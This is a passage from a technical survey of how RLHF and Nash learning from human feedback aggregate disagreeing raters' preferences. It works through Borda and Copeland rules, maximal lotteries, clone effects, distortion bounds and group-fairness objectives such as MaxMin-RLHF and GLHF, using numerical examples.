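The distinction matters when one score per response can't describe the raters. In the example with five raters and three colours, three raters rank blue first and two rank red first, but a policy that matches the best Bradley-Terry scores gives red 51%, blue 38% and green 11%. Matching the reward model spreads the answers out, but it gives the majority's favourite less probability than the minority's, and gives some to green, which every rater likes less than red. Xiao and colleagues want matching only on prompts about opinion or taste,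 where there is no correct answer, so developers would also have to decide which prompts those are.

### Changing what the game pays

Some of the same researchers later asked whether a game could produce this matching. In NLHF, the payoff for a response y against y′ is P(y≻y′), but other payoffs are possible. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study games that have no reference policy and use the payoff Ψ(P(y≻y′)), where Ψ can be any function.

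Shi and colleagues first determine which payoff functions Ψ still give a Condorcet winner all the probability, assuming no exact ties. Every share below one half must have a strictly lower payoff than a tie, and every share above one half must have a payoff at least as high as a tie. Ψ does not have to increase with the share p. A payoff of 1 for any majority and 0 for any minority qualifies, and so does the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). A Condorcet winner with only 51% support therefore gets all the probability even if the payoff for 51% is barely higher than for a tie. Shi and colleagues present this as robustness, because the result is the same even if a learned preference model is wrong about the size of every majority, as long as it has the right side ahead. The minority's preferred response therefore still gets no probability despite such errors.

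The condition is easy to break, but breaking it doesn't by itself help. Suppose the game treats any split closer than 55–45 as a tie. If raters then split 52–48 over two responses, every lottery is an equilibrium, and the model's answer depends on where training began.

Shi and colleagues' main negative result is that no smooth Ψ achieves preference matching, where the equilibrium reproduces the raters' split. They look for a payoff rule that makes a target policy π* the only equilibrium, and the same rule must work for every π* that gives each response some probability. When a response meets itself, the payoff must be a fixed constant C. When two different responses meet, the payoff must be a smooth function of the ratio of their target probabilities, which is all that can be inferred from pairwise preferences under the Bradley-Terry model. Neither C nor the function may depend on n, the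 number of possible responses. They prove that no such rule exists, and the result for Ψ follows.

The reason lies in how equilibria work. If π* is the only equilibrium, it must earn the same average payoff against every response the opponent could give. Demanding this for every target forces the payoff for y against y′ into the form

C + c(π*(y′)/π*(y) + n − 1),

with c a constant. The payoff is free of n only if c is zero, but then every contest pays C and every policy is an equilibrium.

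Matching becomes possible if the payoff may depend on n, the number of possible responses. Suppose there are two responses, a and b, and a 60–40 target. In one such game, the model's payoff is 1 when both players give the same response, −2/3 when the model gives a and the opponent gives b, and −3/2 when the model gives b and the opponent gives a. A model that gives response a 60% of the time then averages zero against either response. At equilibrium the opponent gives response a 40% of the time, so a developer could not simply train the model against copies of itself. Shi and colleagues consider this payoff impractical because n is enormous and unknown for a language model.

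They leave open whether a payoff that is continuous but not smooth could work, and what happens when training again penalises moving away from the reference policy μ. Earlier work on reward models partly answers the second question. If the payoff is the log-odds of the raters' preference and the raters fit the Bradley-Terry model, the payoff for y against y′ is r(y) − r(y′). The opponent's response only adds a constant, so the equilibrium is π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(r(y)/τ). When μ is uniform and τ = 1, this is the preference matching policy. A regularised game can therefore match the raters' split under the same conditions as regularised RLHF, including a reference policy that treats all strings alike. With an ordinary reference policy and τ = 1, the model's odds are the raters' odds multiplied by the reference policy's. If 60% of raters prefer one of two answers and the reference policy gives it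 10% of the time, the trained model gives it 14% of the time.

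## Where Borda-style reward models treat minorities differently

A Bradley-Terry reward model and NLHF favour the same answer when a prompt has only two possible answers, but they can favour different ones when it has three or more. In the example of five raters and three colours, the reward model scores red highest, which the two outvoted raters rank first, while the maximal lottery always picks blue. Whether reward models also protect minorities in other cases depends on why red wins here.

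### Why the fitted scores follow Borda's rule

Suppose developers draw pairs of responses independently from some distribution D over candidates and record which response raters prefer. For a single prompt, fitting a Bradley-Terry model means choosing the scores r that minimise

−E[P(y≻y′) log σ(r(y) − r(y′))],

where the average covers pairs drawn from D. If we raise r(y) slightly, this quantity changes at the rate

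D(y) E[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y≻z)],

with z drawn from D. At the minimum the rate is zero for every response, so

E[σ(r(y) − r(z))] = E[P(y≻z)].

The right-hand side is the Borda score of y. The left-hand side is the average win rate the model predicts for y, which is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. A response with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher r.

The fitted model matches each response's average win rate even when its predictions for individual contests are wrong. In the colour example, it predicts that red beats blue 58% of the time and green 82% of the time. The true rates are 40% and 100%, but both sets of rates average 70%.

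Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied the result to RLHF with raters who disagree. If a response wins every comparison, its fitted score would grow without limit, so the paper adds a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't change the Borda order.

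The proof works for any preference probabilities, including cyclic ones, so it doesn't assume that raters behave as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. It does need independent draws from D and enough comparisons to estimate the shares accurately. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, warns that when preferences are intransitive the training objective no longer corresponds to any clean voting rule, but that is too strong for a model that can give each response its own score.

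The order also carries over to the trained language model. If the candidates came from the reference policy μ and training uses the usual penalty for moving away from μ, the ratio of a response's probability after training to its probability under μ increases with its Borda score. The same holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

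### What Borda's rule rewards

If the candidates are equally common, a rater who ranks them all in effect gives each one a point for every candidate she places below it. A response scores well if most raters place it fairly high, even if few place it first. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support, and report the standard criticism that it can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

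This helps a minority when the majority's second choice is the minority's favourite and the minority ranks the majority's favourite last. Both conditions hold for the five raters. Let a share p of raters rank the colours blue, red, green, and the rest red, green, blue. Red's shares against the other two colours add up to 2 − p and blue's to 2p, so red leads until p reaches two thirds. The maximal lottery gives blue all the probability as soon as p passes one half.

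With more candidates, the minority can be much smaller. Suppose a share p of the raters ranks c first and y last among n candidates, and everyone else ranks y first and c second. Then c receives an average of p(n − 1) + (1 − p)(n − 2) points per rater, and y receives (1 − p)(n − 1). The minority gets its favourite whenever p is more than 1/n. With ten candidates, 11% of the raters can overturn the first choice of the other 89%.

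The minority can also get this result by misreporting, a weakness of standard preference learning that Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. Suppose all five raters rank green last and the two outvoted raters rank blue second. With honest answers, blue wins because its shares add up to 1.6 and red's to 1.4. If the two raters instead choose green over blue, blue falls to 1.2 and red wins. Misreporting doesn't help them under the maximal lottery, which still picks blue because blue beats both rivals by 60% to 40%.

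The majority can retaliate by picking green over red, which lowers red to 0.8 and puts blue back on top. Green then comes second, although every rater honestly ranks it last.

### How the candidates decide the winner

If a response compared with itself counts as a tie, a reward model scores red above blue only when green makes up more than a fifth of the candidates. The same threshold applies to green's share of the opponent's responses in NLHF training. If green is 10% of the candidates and red and blue are 45% each, blue's Borda score is 0.555 and red's is 0.505, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed.

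NLHF training eventually pushes green below that threshold, but the candidates behind a reward model are fixed when developers collect the comparisons. Whether the minority gets its favourite colour therefore depends on how often the model that produced the candidates answered "green". If developers later collect new comparisons from a model that no longer answers "green", a reward model fitted to them will put blue first.

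Paraphrases matter for the same reason. Suppose the raters see four wordings of red, one of blue and one of green, all equally often, and are indifferent between the wordings of red. The extra copies of red reduce green to a sixth of the candidates, so red loses its lead to blue.

The result also depends on how developers pair the responses. According to Stanford's chapter, annotation pipelines may oversample longer or more controversial outputs. If raters mostly saw red next to blue, the fit would give that comparison most of the weight, and blue would come out ahead.

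If green is absent, Borda's rule picks the response that the majority prefers. With only two responses, a response's Borda score is the probability that a rater prefers it to the other, apart from self-comparisons. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show this with the red and blue example, and models they trained switched in the same way.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical example. A company trains a chatbot to help high school students with college admissions, and most of its customers come from high-income families. When asked whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, most prefer other content. The reward model then steers the chatbot away from the subject, which slightly benefits most users but greatly harms the students who need the grant. The researchers suggest a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each response,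 which would make disagreement among raters visible. Someone would still have to decide how the chatbot should handle that disagreement.

### What a near-copy does

Borda's rule can also move away from a compromise, though it does not in the example with three political answers. In that example, 40% of raters rank the answers L, C, R, 35% rank them R, C, L, and 25% rank them C, L, R. C has the highest Borda score and is also the Condorcet winner, so a reward model and the maximal lottery both favor C.

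Now add L2, a slightly worse version of L that every rater places directly below L. The table gives each answer's total, the sum of the shares of raters who prefer it to each of the other answers.

| | L | L2 | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without L2 | 1.05 | – | 1.25 | 0.70 |
| With L2 | 2.05 | 1.05 | 1.85 | 1.05 |

L overtakes C because it beats its copy, L2, 100% of the time, while C beats L2 only 60% of the time. The reward model now gives the highest score to L, the largest group's first choice, although 60% of raters prefer C to L. The 35% who favour R get L instead of C, their second choice. The maximal lottery still gives C every time, since C beats L and L2 by 60% to 40% and R by 65% to 35%.

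The flip depends on raters agreeing that L is better than L2. If they split evenly between the two, L's total is only 1.55 and C stays ahead. Adding a paraphrase that raters find interchangeable with L raises L's total less than adding one with a small flaw that everyone notices.

Language models produce many near-copies because their responses to a prompt cluster around a few answers. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) propose that when a near-copy of a response is added, the two versions should get nearly equal scores and the other scores should barely change. They prove that standard Bradley-Terry fitting fails this requirement, which is stricter than the voting theorists' version, where only the winner must stay the same.

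Their remedy weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Near-copies then share the weight that one response would have had. The guarantee assumes that similar responses get similar preference probabilities, so raters must split almost evenly between an answer and its near-copy. L2 breaks that assumption. If L and L2 each get half the weight of C or R, L's Borda score is 0.60 and C's is 0.58, so L still wins. The weights also depend on how developers choose to measure the distance between two responses.

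The maximal lottery has a similar weakness. Exact copies don't affect the other responses' probabilities, but Halpern and colleagues point out that approximate copies can, however close they are. Suppose 501 of 1,001 raters prefer blue to red, so blue gets all the probability. Someone then adds a slightly better wording of red, which most raters prefer to the original and which one of blue's supporters prefers to blue. The new wording beats both other responses and gets all the probability. This can happen only when a contest is almost tied, whereas under Borda's rule a single copy overturned a 60–40 majority in the political example.

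### Majority-vote labels and Copeland's rule

Developers can unintentionally remove these differences by fitting the reward model to majority-vote labels, as many projects do. Every preference probability then becomes one or zero, and the Borda theorem still applies to these new probabilities. A response's average win rate becomes the share of majority contests it wins, so the scores follow Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many of those contests they win.

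Under this rule, blue wins two contests, red one and green none. In the political example with the near-copy, C wins three contests and L wins two. A Condorcet winner now has the highest win rate whatever the sampling frequencies, because it loses to no other response and every other response loses to it. The minority loses the chance it had under Borda's rule, because that chance depended on which other candidates were included.

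When there is a Condorcet winner, fitting a reward model to majority-vote labels and then training with a weak penalty therefore moves the model toward the same response as NLHF. Switching to NLHF would not change which raters lose. The two approaches still differ when there is a cycle, as with Ana, Bob and Carla, because the maximal lottery mixes the colours evenly and equal reward scores don't require an even mix.

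Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, recommend majority-vote labels for this reason and call the method "Copeland RLHF". They prove that, when every rater ranks every response and each response has its own score, the method always ranks a Condorcet winner first and never ranks a response above one that all raters prefer.

### Whether ordinary reward models already pick the majority's winner

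*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* examines why RLHF works well in practice even though Borda's rule can miss a Condorcet winner. Xiao, Shi and colleagues attribute this to developers usually collecting only one judgment per pair, so each recorded preference is already one or zero, as if a majority vote had decided it. If a response wins all its recorded comparisons, the fitted model gives it the highest score.

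This is true of the labels, but the labels may not reflect the raters' preferences. Suppose developers show each pair of colours to one of the five raters, chosen at random. Red always beats green. In 40% of cases red also beats blue, so it wins overall. Blue, the true Condorcet winner, beats both rivals in only 36% of cases, and in the remaining 24% the labels form a cycle.

The cited labelling procedure widens the gap. A single labeller ranks four to nine responses to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons. The "Condorcet winner" in those comparisons is whichever response that person ranked first, so the theorem implies nothing about a majority of raters.

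A reward model also learns from many prompts at once. If it treats a thousand similar prompts alike, the single judgments on each prompt combine into shares such as 60% for blue over red, and the Borda result applies again. The theorem doesn't settle how far real reward models pool their data this way, which is an empirical question. Xiao, Shi and colleagues call the agreement with majority rule "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of labels. They also don't consider majority rule sufficient, and write that a model that gives only the majority's answer in a 60–40 split raises concerns about fairness.

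The rules also agree, without any change to the labels, when the raters' preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. A response with a higher score then beats one with a lower score by majority, so the top-scored response is the Condorcet winner. Even when the rules disagree, a Condorcet winner has an above-average Borda score, because more than half the raters prefer it to each other candidate and the average score over all candidates is one half. A reward model can rank it below a broader compromise, as with blue, but not last.

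### When even a unanimous preference fails

The Borda theorem assumes that each response's score can be set independently of the others. Under that assumption, a response that every rater prefers to another always gets the higher score, provided that each rater's preferences form a consistent ranking. Real reward models compute all scores from one shared set of parameters, so they can score responses that no rater has seen.

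Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest model of this kind, in which each response has a fixed list of features and its score is a weighted sum of them. They prove that the Bradley-Terry fit and a broad family of similar fits can rank a response below another that every rater likes less. These fits can also miss the majority's ranking even when some choice of weights would reproduce it.

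A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are four answers to a prompt.

| Answer | Length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 words | 75% |
| Medium | 200 words | 75% |
| Medium, corrected | 200 words | 76% |
| Long | 400 words | 95% |

Three quarters of the raters prefer longer answers and one quarter prefer shorter ones. Between two answers of the same length, all of them prefer the more accurate one, so every rater prefers the corrected medium-length answer to the uncorrected one. If every pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting reward model adds about 0.75 to the score for each extra hundred words and subtracts about 0.03 for each extra percentage point of accuracy, so it scores the corrected answer lower than the uncorrected one.

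The negative weight on accuracy comes from the other comparisons. Raters split 75 to 25 on every pair of answers with different lengths, and scores evenly spaced from short to medium to long fit those splits best. Length alone would put the long answer twice as far above the medium one as the medium one is above the short one. Penalising accuracy narrows the gap between the long and medium answers. This improves the fit on five comparisons but worsens it on the sixth, the one on which all raters agree.

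Majority-vote labels don't solve this. Ge and colleagues show that these labels recover the majority's ranking whenever a weighted sum can express it, but that any rule of this type that uses only majority verdicts will sometimes contradict a unanimous preference. A comparison gets the same label whether 51% of raters agree or all of them do, so the labels don't show which preferences are unanimous. Their variant of Copeland's rule satisfies both conditions by treating unanimous preferences as constraints.

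Developers often train the features together with the weights, so assuming fixed features is a simplification. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that the failure also occurs in richer classes of reward model. Raters are rarely unanimous, so the result matters mainly as a warning about the Borda theorem. If shared parameters can reverse a preference that every rater holds, they can also reverse the narrower advantage that Borda's rule gives a minority's favourite. The preference models in NLHF also have shared parameters and may misjudge some pairs, but these theorems cover only models that give each response a single score.

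## Total welfare, strength of preference and the worst-off group

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, y1 and y2, and raters value each on a scale from 0 (worthless) to 1 (ideal). To 51% of raters, y1 is worth 0.6 and y2 is worth 0.5. To the other 49%, y1 is worth 0 and y2 is worth 1. Utilitarian welfare, the average utility across raters, is about 0.31 if the model gives y1 and about 0.75 if it gives y2. Switching from y1 to y2 lowers each majority rater's utility by 0.1 and raises each minority rater's by 1.

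If every rater always picks the response she values more, y1 wins 51% of the comparisons and the maximal lottery gives it all the probability. A Bradley-Terry reward model also scores y1 higher. No rule could correct this mistake using only the comparisons, because they would be the same if the 51% valued y1 at 1 and y2 at 0, in which case y1 would have the higher total welfare.

### Why noisy answers carry strength of preference

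Raters don't always pick the response they value more, especially when the choice is close. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, model this by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to each rater separately. A rater who gets utility u(y) from y and u(y′) from y′ picks y with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(y′))). At η = 0 raters choose at random, and as η grows they come closer to always picking the response they value more. P(y≻y′) is then the probability that a randomly drawn rater picks y over y′.

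| η | How often the 51% pick y1 | How often the 49% pick y2 | y2's share of all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 60% |
| 5 | 62% | 99% | 68% |
| 20 | 88% | >99.9% | 55% |
| 39 | 98% | >99.9% | 50% |
| 60 | 99.8% | >99.9% | 49% |

At η = 5, y2 wins about 68% of comparisons, so the maximal lottery gives it all the probability, although only 49% of raters value it more. The majority raters prefer y1 only slightly, so many of their answers cancel out. On average, each majority rater adds a net 0.24 votes for y1 (0.62 − 0.38) and each minority rater adds a net 0.99 for y2, so one minority rater outweighs four majority raters.

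When utility gaps are small relative to the noise, σ(ηd) is close to ½ + ηd/4, where d is the gap. The share of raters who pick y2 is then roughly one half plus η/4 times the difference in average utility, so the vote measures welfare directly. For larger gaps the curve flattens, and a rater who already picks her favourite 99% of the time can barely pick it more often if her preference gets stronger. Here the minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's but counts only four times as much.

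Noise therefore only partly corrects for strength of preference. In this example, y2 has the higher welfare whenever the minority exceeds about 9% of raters, but at η = 5 it wins the comparisons only when the minority exceeds about 20%. If 15% of raters feel strongly about y2, y1 still wins 53% to 47% and gets all the probability, although its welfare is 0.51 and y2's is 0.575.

The majority wins again only when η reaches about 39. A rater with that η would choose a worthless response over an ideal one about once in 10¹⁷ comparisons, which no human rater could match. Thin majorities with weak preferences could still be a problem in practice, because the result depends on the kind of noise. If all raters pressed the wrong button 5% of the time, however much they cared, y1 would still win 50.9% of comparisons. The model also gives everyone the same η. If the majority raters had η = 40 and the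 minority raters η = 5, y1 would win 50.4%, so a group that answers more carefully gets more weight than its utilities justify.

### How much welfare a rule can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure a rule by its distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that the rule achieves from the comparisons it sees. A rule with a distortion of 1 always finds the best response, while a rule with a distortion of 2 achieves, in the worst case, half the best achievable average utility.

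Their results assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that all raters follow the formula above with the same η, and that the number of raters grows without limit. They consider one prompt at a time, and a fixed distribution supplies the two responses in each comparison. The bounds all use the quantity

K = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to 1 when η is small and close to η/2 when η is large.

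| Rule | Distortion | At η = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule, with one comparison per rater and many candidates | at least K | at least 2.53 |
| Maximal lottery | K | 2.53 |
| Borda's rule | more than K, at most K² | between 3.48 and 6.42 |

The lower limit for Borda's rule applies with three or more candidates, and it is K multiplied by the largest value that

1 − γ + (σ(ηγ) − ½)/(σ(η) − ½)

takes for γ between 0 and 1. It approaches η as η grows, which is about twice the maximal lottery's figure. Since Bradley-Terry scores rank responses by Borda score, the same limits apply to standard RLHF once developers remove the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

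Gölz and colleagues set η by supposing that a rater picks the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, which makes η about 4.6 and K about 2.34. If the rate were 0.1%, K would be about 3.5. The guarantee weakens as raters become more reliable, because reliable answers carry less information about strength of preference, and it disappears when answers are error-free. For example, if 51% of raters value y1 at 0.001 and y2 at 0, while 49% value y1 at 0 and y2 at 1, the maximal lottery always gives y1 and achieves about 1/960 of the available welfare.

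The proof that every rule has a distortion of at least K uses an intense minority. A few raters value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at a tiny amount. Gölz and colleagues choose the size of the minority so that every comparison comes out at exactly 50%. With only one answer from each rater, the data are then fair coin flips and contain no information about which response is special. Any rule can therefore pick it only by chance, and with many candidates will usually pick another. With few candidates, the chance of picking it is higher, so the proof gives a weaker limit, about 2.0 for ten candidates at η = 5.

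The maximal lottery can come close to a distortion of K with only two responses. Suppose that η = 5, that 19% of raters value y2 at 1 and y1 at 0, and that the other 81% value y1 at 0.1 and y2 at 0. Then y1 narrowly wins and gets all the probability. Its welfare is 0.081 and y2's is 0.19, a ratio of 2.35. If each majority rater got an extra 0.5 from either response, nobody's choices would change and y2's welfare would still be 0.109 higher, but the ratio would fall to 1.22. Distortion is a ratio, so it depends on where the scale puts zero. It is largest when most raters get almost nothing from any response.

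### Why a majority rule has the better worst case

The maximal lottery rule ignores outvoted raters on each prompt, but it has the best guarantee for average welfare. A random rater choosing between a response drawn from a maximal lottery p and one drawn from any other lottery, including the lottery w with the highest average welfare, picks p's response at least half the time. Her choices partly reflect how strong her preferences are, so w's average welfare can't be much higher than p's.

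The proof makes "much better" precise by bounding the curve with straight lines. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(η(u − v)) − ½ ≤ η(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η.

Here u is a rater's utility from p's response, v is her utility from w's, 1/4 is the curve's steepest slope, and ℓ is its average slope between gaps of 0 and 1. Averaged over raters, the left side is p's lead over w, which is never negative, and the right side is η(W(p)/4 − ℓW(w)), where W is average utility. Therefore W(w)/W(p) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals K.

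A response with the highest Borda score has no such guarantee against the best response, because Borda's rule compares both with the average candidate. The proof for Borda's rule therefore has to use the inequality twice, which gives K². The following example, simplified from Gölz and colleagues, shows how Borda's rule can go wrong at η = 5.

| Raters | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
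| 4% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 91% | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Average utility | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.027 |

Response a wins 50.1% of its comparisons with b and 50.8% of those with c, so the maximal lottery gives it all the probability. It also has the highest welfare. But c beats b more often than a does, winning 50.9% of their comparisons. If b makes up more than half of the candidates, and a and c are equally common among the rest, c has the highest Borda score. The reward model then favours the response with the lowest welfare, which only the nearly indifferent raters prefer. Borda's rule protected an outvoted minority in the example with five raters and three colours, but here it overrides two small groups with strong preferences, while the majority rule does not override them.

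Gölz and colleagues show that NLHF keeps the same guarantee of K under a limit on KL divergence from the reference policy μ, relative to the best policy within that limit. The result carries over to the usual penalty, but the benchmark then includes only policies at least as close to μ as the trained model. If the model barely moves from μ, it is compared only with policies that also stay close to μ, so we can infer little about its welfare from the guarantee.

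For RLHF, limiting divergence from the reference policy can make distortion far worse, growing exponentially with η. In one construction with η = 10, about one rater in 2,200 values response b at 1 and everything else at 0. The others value c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. The reference policy almost never gives c, and the limit on divergence keeps it rare, so the choice is effectively between a and b. Nearly every rater is better off with a. But almost all comparisons involve c, and against c, response b wins 0.050% of the time and a only 0.035%, because of the one rater in 2,200. The reward model therefore scores b above a, training moves the model to b, and average utility ends up about 220 times lower than it could be.

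This requires a and b together to make up less than about 0.065% of the candidates while the reference policy produces almost nothing but a and b. Developers often draw candidates from the reference policy, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that case. They prove that the distortion has no limit at any η if developers choose the pairs so that some responses are compared with each other more often than chance would produce. However, the case against reward models may weaken. Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up, co-written by Haghtalab, whose title describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

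### Good averages and badly served groups

High average welfare doesn't protect any particular group. Suppose 60% of raters value y1 at 1 and y2 at 0, and 40% value them the other way round. The maximal lottery always gives y1, for an average utility of 0.6. No lottery can do better, so its distortion is exactly 1, but the 40% get a utility of 0. The distortion guarantee that makes majority rule look good when a minority has intense preferences doesn't protect a minority whose preferences are only as strong as everyone else's.

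Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, seek a good result within every group, which they measure by comparing the group's average utility with what it would get from its own best single lottery. In the example, the 40% group gets an average utility of 0 but could have had 1, so its group distortion is infinite. No single lottery can give both groups their best result, but a model that knows which group a user belongs to can give each user the response they prefer. The average utility is then 1, higher than under any fixed lottery.

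Their algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), trains one policy whose answers depend on a user's group memberships. A user may belong to several groups, and the developer names the groups in advance. GLHF aims for a version of the maximal lottery for each group, in which no fixed lottery beats the policy's answers by more than a small error, averaged over the group's members. By the same straight-line argument, each group's distortion is then at most about K. Brodkey and colleagues also prove that a group's distortion approaches 1 if almost everyone in it has the same favourite response and the limit on divergence permits it.

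The error for a group depends on the expected number of its members among the raters, so a group a tenth as large needs ten times as many raters in total for the same guarantee. The method also requires data on group membership, both in training and when people use the model. If the information about users is unrelated to their preferences, the guarantee can't be better than K, as with a single lottery.

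Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on human ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and used held-out ratings to measure welfare. The mean distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 under GLHF and 1.28 under NLHF, which corresponds to roughly 93% and 78% of the group's best achievable utility. Both figures are far from the theoretical worst cases, but people probably disagree less strongly about coffee than about politics.

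### What one comparison per rater cannot identify

A developer who wants to maximise welfare, or to help the worst-off raters, needs to know how preferences are distributed. At η = 5, a 68% share for y2 is consistent with both the intense minority, in which welfare differs by 0.44, and a population in which every rater prefers y2 by 0.15. Halpern and colleagues explain that such ambiguity arises whenever the curve linking utility gaps to choices isn't a straight line. With two responses, even knowing the exact preference probability may not be enough to tell which has the higher welfare.

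The problem is worse for egalitarian objectives, which depend on how utility is distributed among people. Responses y1 and y2 each win half the comparisons between them if all raters are indifferent, but also if half the raters love y1 and hate y2 and the other half feel the opposite. Suppose a third response is worth 0.5 to everyone. Whether it would help the worst-off depends on which of these populations the developer has, and the developer can't tell from comparisons between y1 and y2.

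Having each rater compare y1 and y2 twice separates the two cases, because it shows whether the same people keep choosing the same side. One answer per rater shows only the average tendency. If the errors in the two answers are independent, indifferent raters repeat their first answer half the time, while sharply divided raters, with a utility gap of 1 and η = 5, repeat theirs 98.7% of the time.

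In practice a rater may remember her first answer, so it makes more sense to ask her about a different pair. This works if both choices depend on the same underlying tastes. Halpern and colleagues report two results of this kind, one by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis and the other from a 2026 paper by Ge and others, *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*. Both assume that each rater's utility is a weighted sum of a response's known features, such as length or formality. Raters answer with Bradley-Terry noise in the first model and without errors in the second. In both models, one comparison per rater isn't enough to determine which of two responses an egalitarian objective should favour. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the whole distribution of rater types, and the developer can then optimise any welfare objective.

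Halpern and colleagues mention that it can also help to ask raters for the best of three responses, or to record how long they take to answer, since a slow answer may indicate a weak preference.

The extra information helps only a rule that uses it, and NLHF and Bradley-Terry reward models use only preference probabilities. Gölz and colleagues prove that even with two or more comparisons per rater, the limit of K still applies to every rule that gives a Condorcet loser (a response that loses to every other) a probability of at most 1/m with m candidates. Borda's rule and maximal lotteries both meet this condition. In the proof, the intense minority's favourite narrowly loses to every other response, yet has the highest welfare. A rule that chose it would be choosing a Condorcet loser, which most voting theorists would count as a defect.

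### Nash welfare and the worst-off group

Nash welfare is the product of the raters' utilities. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives 3 to half the raters and 1 to the other half. The average utility is 2 in both cases. For a pair of raters, one from each half, the products are 4 and 3, so Nash welfare is higher for the even response. The product is zero if any rater's utility is zero, so a policy that maximises it gives every rater some utility whenever possible.

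In the 60–40 example, if the model gives y1 with probability p, the larger group's utility is p and the smaller group's is 1 − p. Maximizing Nash welfare means maximizing p^0.6 (1 − p)^0.4, which gives p = 0.6, so the responses split in the same proportion as the raters.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, follow the egalitarian principle of looking after whoever is worst off. Leaving out the penalty for moving away from μ, the objective is

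max over π of the minimum over groups g of W_g(π),

where W_g(π) is the average utility of group g under policy π. Chakraborty and colleagues, who tested the method on GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B, motivate it with a theorem about training on a single reward model. The theorem sets a minimum for how far such a model falls short of the policy that would suit a given group best. This minimum rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the raters falls. They call it an impossibility result, but it says only that one reward model can't be ideal for groups that disagree. With two groups, it applies to the majority as well as the minority.

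If two groups prefer opposite responses, and each gets utility 1 from its preferred response and 0 from the other, their expected utilities are p and 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives the first group's preferred response. The smaller of the two is largest at p = ½, so maximizing the worst-off group's utility means giving each response half the time, regardless of how many raters each group has.

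| Objective | y1's share, 60–40 split | y1's share, 99–1 split | Average utility, 99–1 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average welfare, or maximal lottery | 100% | 100% | 0.99 |
| Nash welfare | 60% | 99% | 0.98 |
| Worst-off group | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

By design, the worst-off-group objective gives 1% of raters the same influence as the other 99%. Some people will think this is right when the 1% would otherwise suffer serious harm. But if the groups disagree about whether answers should be formal or chatty, 99% of raters get the wrong style half the time so that the other 1% can get their preferred style half the time.

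The worst-off group is not always the minority. In the example at the start of this section, always giving y2 leaves the 51% with 0.5 and the 49% with 1, so the majority is worse off. The objective therefore raises y1's probability to about 45%, where both groups get 0.545. Each majority rater gains less than 0.05, each minority rater loses about 0.45, and average welfare drops from 0.75 to 0.55. Maximizing Nash welfare would always give y2, because the minority's loss from moving away from it is much larger than the majority's gain.

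Comparing groups in this way also requires a common zero point, which can't be inferred from choices. Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on the difference between two utilities, so adding 0.2 to both of a group's scores fits its comparisons equally well. If a developer does this to the smaller group in the 60–40 example, the groups become equally well off at p = 0.6, and y1's share rises from 50% to 60%. Adding a constant to someone's utilities doesn't change how policies rank on average welfare, because it changes every policy's total by the same amount. Doubling one group's utilities can change that ranking, because it doubles the group's weight in the average, but it leaves the Nash-optimal policy unchanged.

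MaxMin-RLHF also has to work out which group each rater belongs to. Its expectation-maximisation algorithm alternates between estimating the groups from the raters' comparisons and refitting a reward model for each group. The results on identification imply that this can fail if each rater supplies only one comparison. The outcome also depends on the number of groups. If a third group, with 1% of raters, values only a third response, the objective gives each of the three responses a third of the probability. If the developer merges those raters into a larger group whose other members all favour y1, the third response gets no probability.

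## Rules that give each group a proportional share

When raters split 60–40 over two responses, a proportional rule gives the majority's response 60% of the time and the minority's 40%. Maximising Nash welfare did the same in the earlier example, but it needs the raters' utilities. The rules in this section need only rankings or comparisons.

### Following a randomly drawn rater

The simplest proportional rule is random dictatorship. For each answer, it draws one rater at random and gives the response that rater ranks first, so a response's probability equals the share of raters who rank it first. With the five raters and three colours, the model answers blue 60% of the time, red 40% and green never. A persistent minority of 40% gets its preferred response 40% of the time instead of never.

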